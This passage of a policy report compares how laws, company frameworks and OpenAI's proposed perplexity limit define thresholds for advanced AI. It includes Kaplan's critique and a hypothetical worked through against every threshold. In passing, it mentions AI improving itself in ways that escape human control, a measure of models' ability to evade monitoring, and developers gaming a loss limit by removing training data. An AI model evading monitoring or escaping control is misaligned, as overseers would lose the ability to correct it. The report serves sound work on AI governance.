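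These laws use computing power to decide which developers have duties, but not to decide which abilities are dangerous. SB 53 leaves large developers to set their own capability thresholds, but they can be fined for misleading the public about whether they follow them, so company frameworks have some legal force. The law still allows a company to raise its thresholds if it publishes the change and its reasons. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

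### How laws and bills define general AI and superintelligence

Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 defines AGI. Their wording, and that of a US Senate bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, can be compared by the standard each one uses:

| Text | Term | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI model | Significant generality, and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks |
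| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities | As capable as the most advanced general-purpose models |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier model | Training with more than 10^26 operations |
| Senate bill | Artificial superintelligence | As good as people or better across most domains or tasks, with two further conditions |

The European definition of a general-purpose model is close to Agüera y Arcas's idea of AGI, because both allow a model to be general without matching people. The standard for "high-impact capabilities" is relative to other models, so it rises whenever the best AI improves. A model could lose this status without changing if its competitors overtook it.

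The Senate bill, by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, does use people as the standard. An AI could meet that standard by matching people at most tasks, so the bill's "superintelligence" is closer to what most researchers call AGI. In this respect, the bill's definition is easier to meet than the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires AI to outperform people. The bill also requires a superintelligence to be able to work autonomously for long periods in open-ended settings, and potentially to be able to improve itself in ways that could escape human control.

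A system must meet all three of the bill's conditions to count as a superintelligence. One that was extremely good at improving itself but worse than people at most other things would not qualify. The bill's proposed testing programme has a separate threshold, so it would still cover that system if its training had used more than 10^26 operations.

### The proposal to limit superintelligence

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. OpenAI presents this as a way to keep building more capable AI while people retain control.

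According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's proposal suggests only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. It does not specify where that limit should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen if one did not.

For a measure, Altman and Brockman adopted an idea that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its score depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

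log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here p₁ to pₙ are those probabilities and n is the number of tokens. Researchers also call the result the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of OpenAI's results. Assuming natural logarithms, as in the formula, they correspond to the following typical probabilities (geometric means) for the correct token:

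| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so perplexity would remain a useful measure of general intelligence no matter how much of the research AI did. He proposes that companies agree not to cross a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of such a milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

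A perplexity threshold avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold, because a more efficient algorithm lowers perplexity even if the developer uses no more chips. Developers can also measure perplexity during pretraining, the first stage of training, before the finished model can do any harm. But the scale has no marked human level. To use perplexity to limit how far AI exceeds people, companies would first have to work out which abilities correspond to which scores. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores.

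### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own record of losses and called the measure an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The first is that perplexity reflects only pretraining. Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and use tools, can make a model far more capable without improving its score. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports these examples, with abilities measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

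| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but differ by 15.5 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but is 12 points behind o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

Companies could also manipulate the score by changing the training data or the format of the test. Suppose the limit is a loss of 0.80 and a model is at 0.79. Its developer could raise the loss above the limit by removing some training data that resembled the test, without making the model much less useful.

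Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on loss would lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaced. The limit would then change how companies make AI more capable, but wouldn't necessarily slow them down.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence of how much a limit might slow progress. Among models that anyone can download, scores on the capability index rose about half as fast when perplexity stayed the same. At that rate, a year's progress would take about 23 months (95% confidence interval 16 to 34 months). These results may not apply to the leading private models, and a limit would slow companies less if it led them to put more effort into other methods.

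Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. For example, suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. If the first divides the passage into 1,500 tokens and the second into 2,000, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.60. A limit of 0.70 would stop only the second model.

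Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this problem, but companies would still need a common test passage that none of them had trained on, and someone to check that they hadn't. Until then, as oaoage notes, the trends at OpenAI and Anthropic can be compared, but not the individual scores.

Kaplan's objections are strong against a limit based on perplexity alone, but Pachocki didn't propose quite that. If there were also a limit on measured abilities, o3 could not have passed just because its loss was high. According to oaoage, Anthropic favours a combination of measures that includes overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. But more measures also mean more arguments about what to do when their results conflict.

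### A comparison of the triggers

A good trigger is measurable, gives enough warning, rarely causes false alarms and does not leave the decision to someone who profits from a particular answer. None of the existing ones does well on all four:

| Trigger | Can people measure it? | Does it fire early enough? | How often would it fire wrongly? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of AGI | Only after choosing a definition | Possibly after AI has automated much of AI research | Depends on the definition | Usually the developer |
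| An assistant for every researcher (OpenAI's High) | Roughly, with surveys and trials | Yes | Fairly often, since useful assistants may not cause rapid progress | OpenAI |
| Doubled progress (Anthropic) | Only with internal data and wide error margins | Only if the company predicts the acceleration | Seldom, because AI must be a plausible cause | Anthropic |
| Training compute | Yes, fairly precisely | Yes, before training starts | Often, and it misses efficient models | Legislators and regulators |
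| Perplexity | Yes, but not yet across companies | Yes, during pretraining | Sometimes, and it misses gains from reinforcement learning | Nobody yet |

The triggers that are easiest to measure are the least useful for judging danger. Training compute can be measured precisely, but it is a weak indicator of what a model can do. The pace of research matters a great deal and is hard to measure even with access to a company's data.

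The right balance between early warnings and false alarms depends on what crossing the threshold triggers. If an independent group then tests the model, a false alarm wastes some time and money, and an early warning is worth many false alarms. It makes sense to require better evidence if the company has to stop development, because a false alarm could then cost billions. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more measurable thresholds with lighter duties. One such threshold could be based on AI's share of research work, which is among the figures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

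Deciding who judges whether a model has crossed a threshold is harder than setting the threshold. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR was free to publish its main conclusions even though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence, which suggests that such access helps, but an evaluator that can only publish an opinion can't make a company stop.

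### A system that automates most research but is not AGI

Suppose an AI does 90% of a laboratory's research work ten times as fast as people did. By the project formula, research runs 5.3 times as fast. Suppose also that AI progress speeds up by the same factor and is still accelerating. The AI scores 80% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, with no points for long-term memory or hearing and full marks in everything else. It is worse than people at most paid jobs. Its developer used 6 × 10^25 operations to train it. Its log-perplexity is 0.72, and a shared limit is set at 0.70.

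| Threshold | Has the system crossed it? |
|---|---|
| AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it | No, because it scores less than 100% |
| AGI in OpenAI's charter | No |
| Superintelligence in the Senate bill | No, because it is worse than people at most tasks |
| OpenAI's High | Yes |
| OpenAI's Critical | Yes, if the pace lasts for several months |
| Anthropic's research threshold | Yes, because progress has more than doubled |
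| Google DeepMind's first level | Yes |
| Google DeepMind's second level | No, if every team still needs people for some of the work |
| EU AI Act | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | No |
| The supposed perplexity limit | No |

The system meets none of the three definitions based on broad human ability, but it reaches at least one level in every company's framework. The results for the two laws differ only because California's threshold is ten times as high as Europe's.

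Some of the other results also depend on the assumptions. Faster research does not always produce equally fast progress. If AI progress were only 2.65 times as fast, half the assumed figure, the system would still cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's Critical threshold.

OpenAI's test of research pace would also give a late warning, because in three months at 5.3 times the normal speed the laboratory would make about 16 months of ordinary progress. The test for a superhuman research-scientist agent is supposed to give an earlier warning, but a system that still needs people for a tenth of the work might not meet it.

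The consequences would depend on which company owned the system. If OpenAI judged the system Critical, the company would have to halt development until it had worked out what safeguards were needed. Anthropic would have to report on the risks, and get an outside review if it withheld important evidence from the public. Anthropic's policy would allow it to continue development if a careless rival were close behind.
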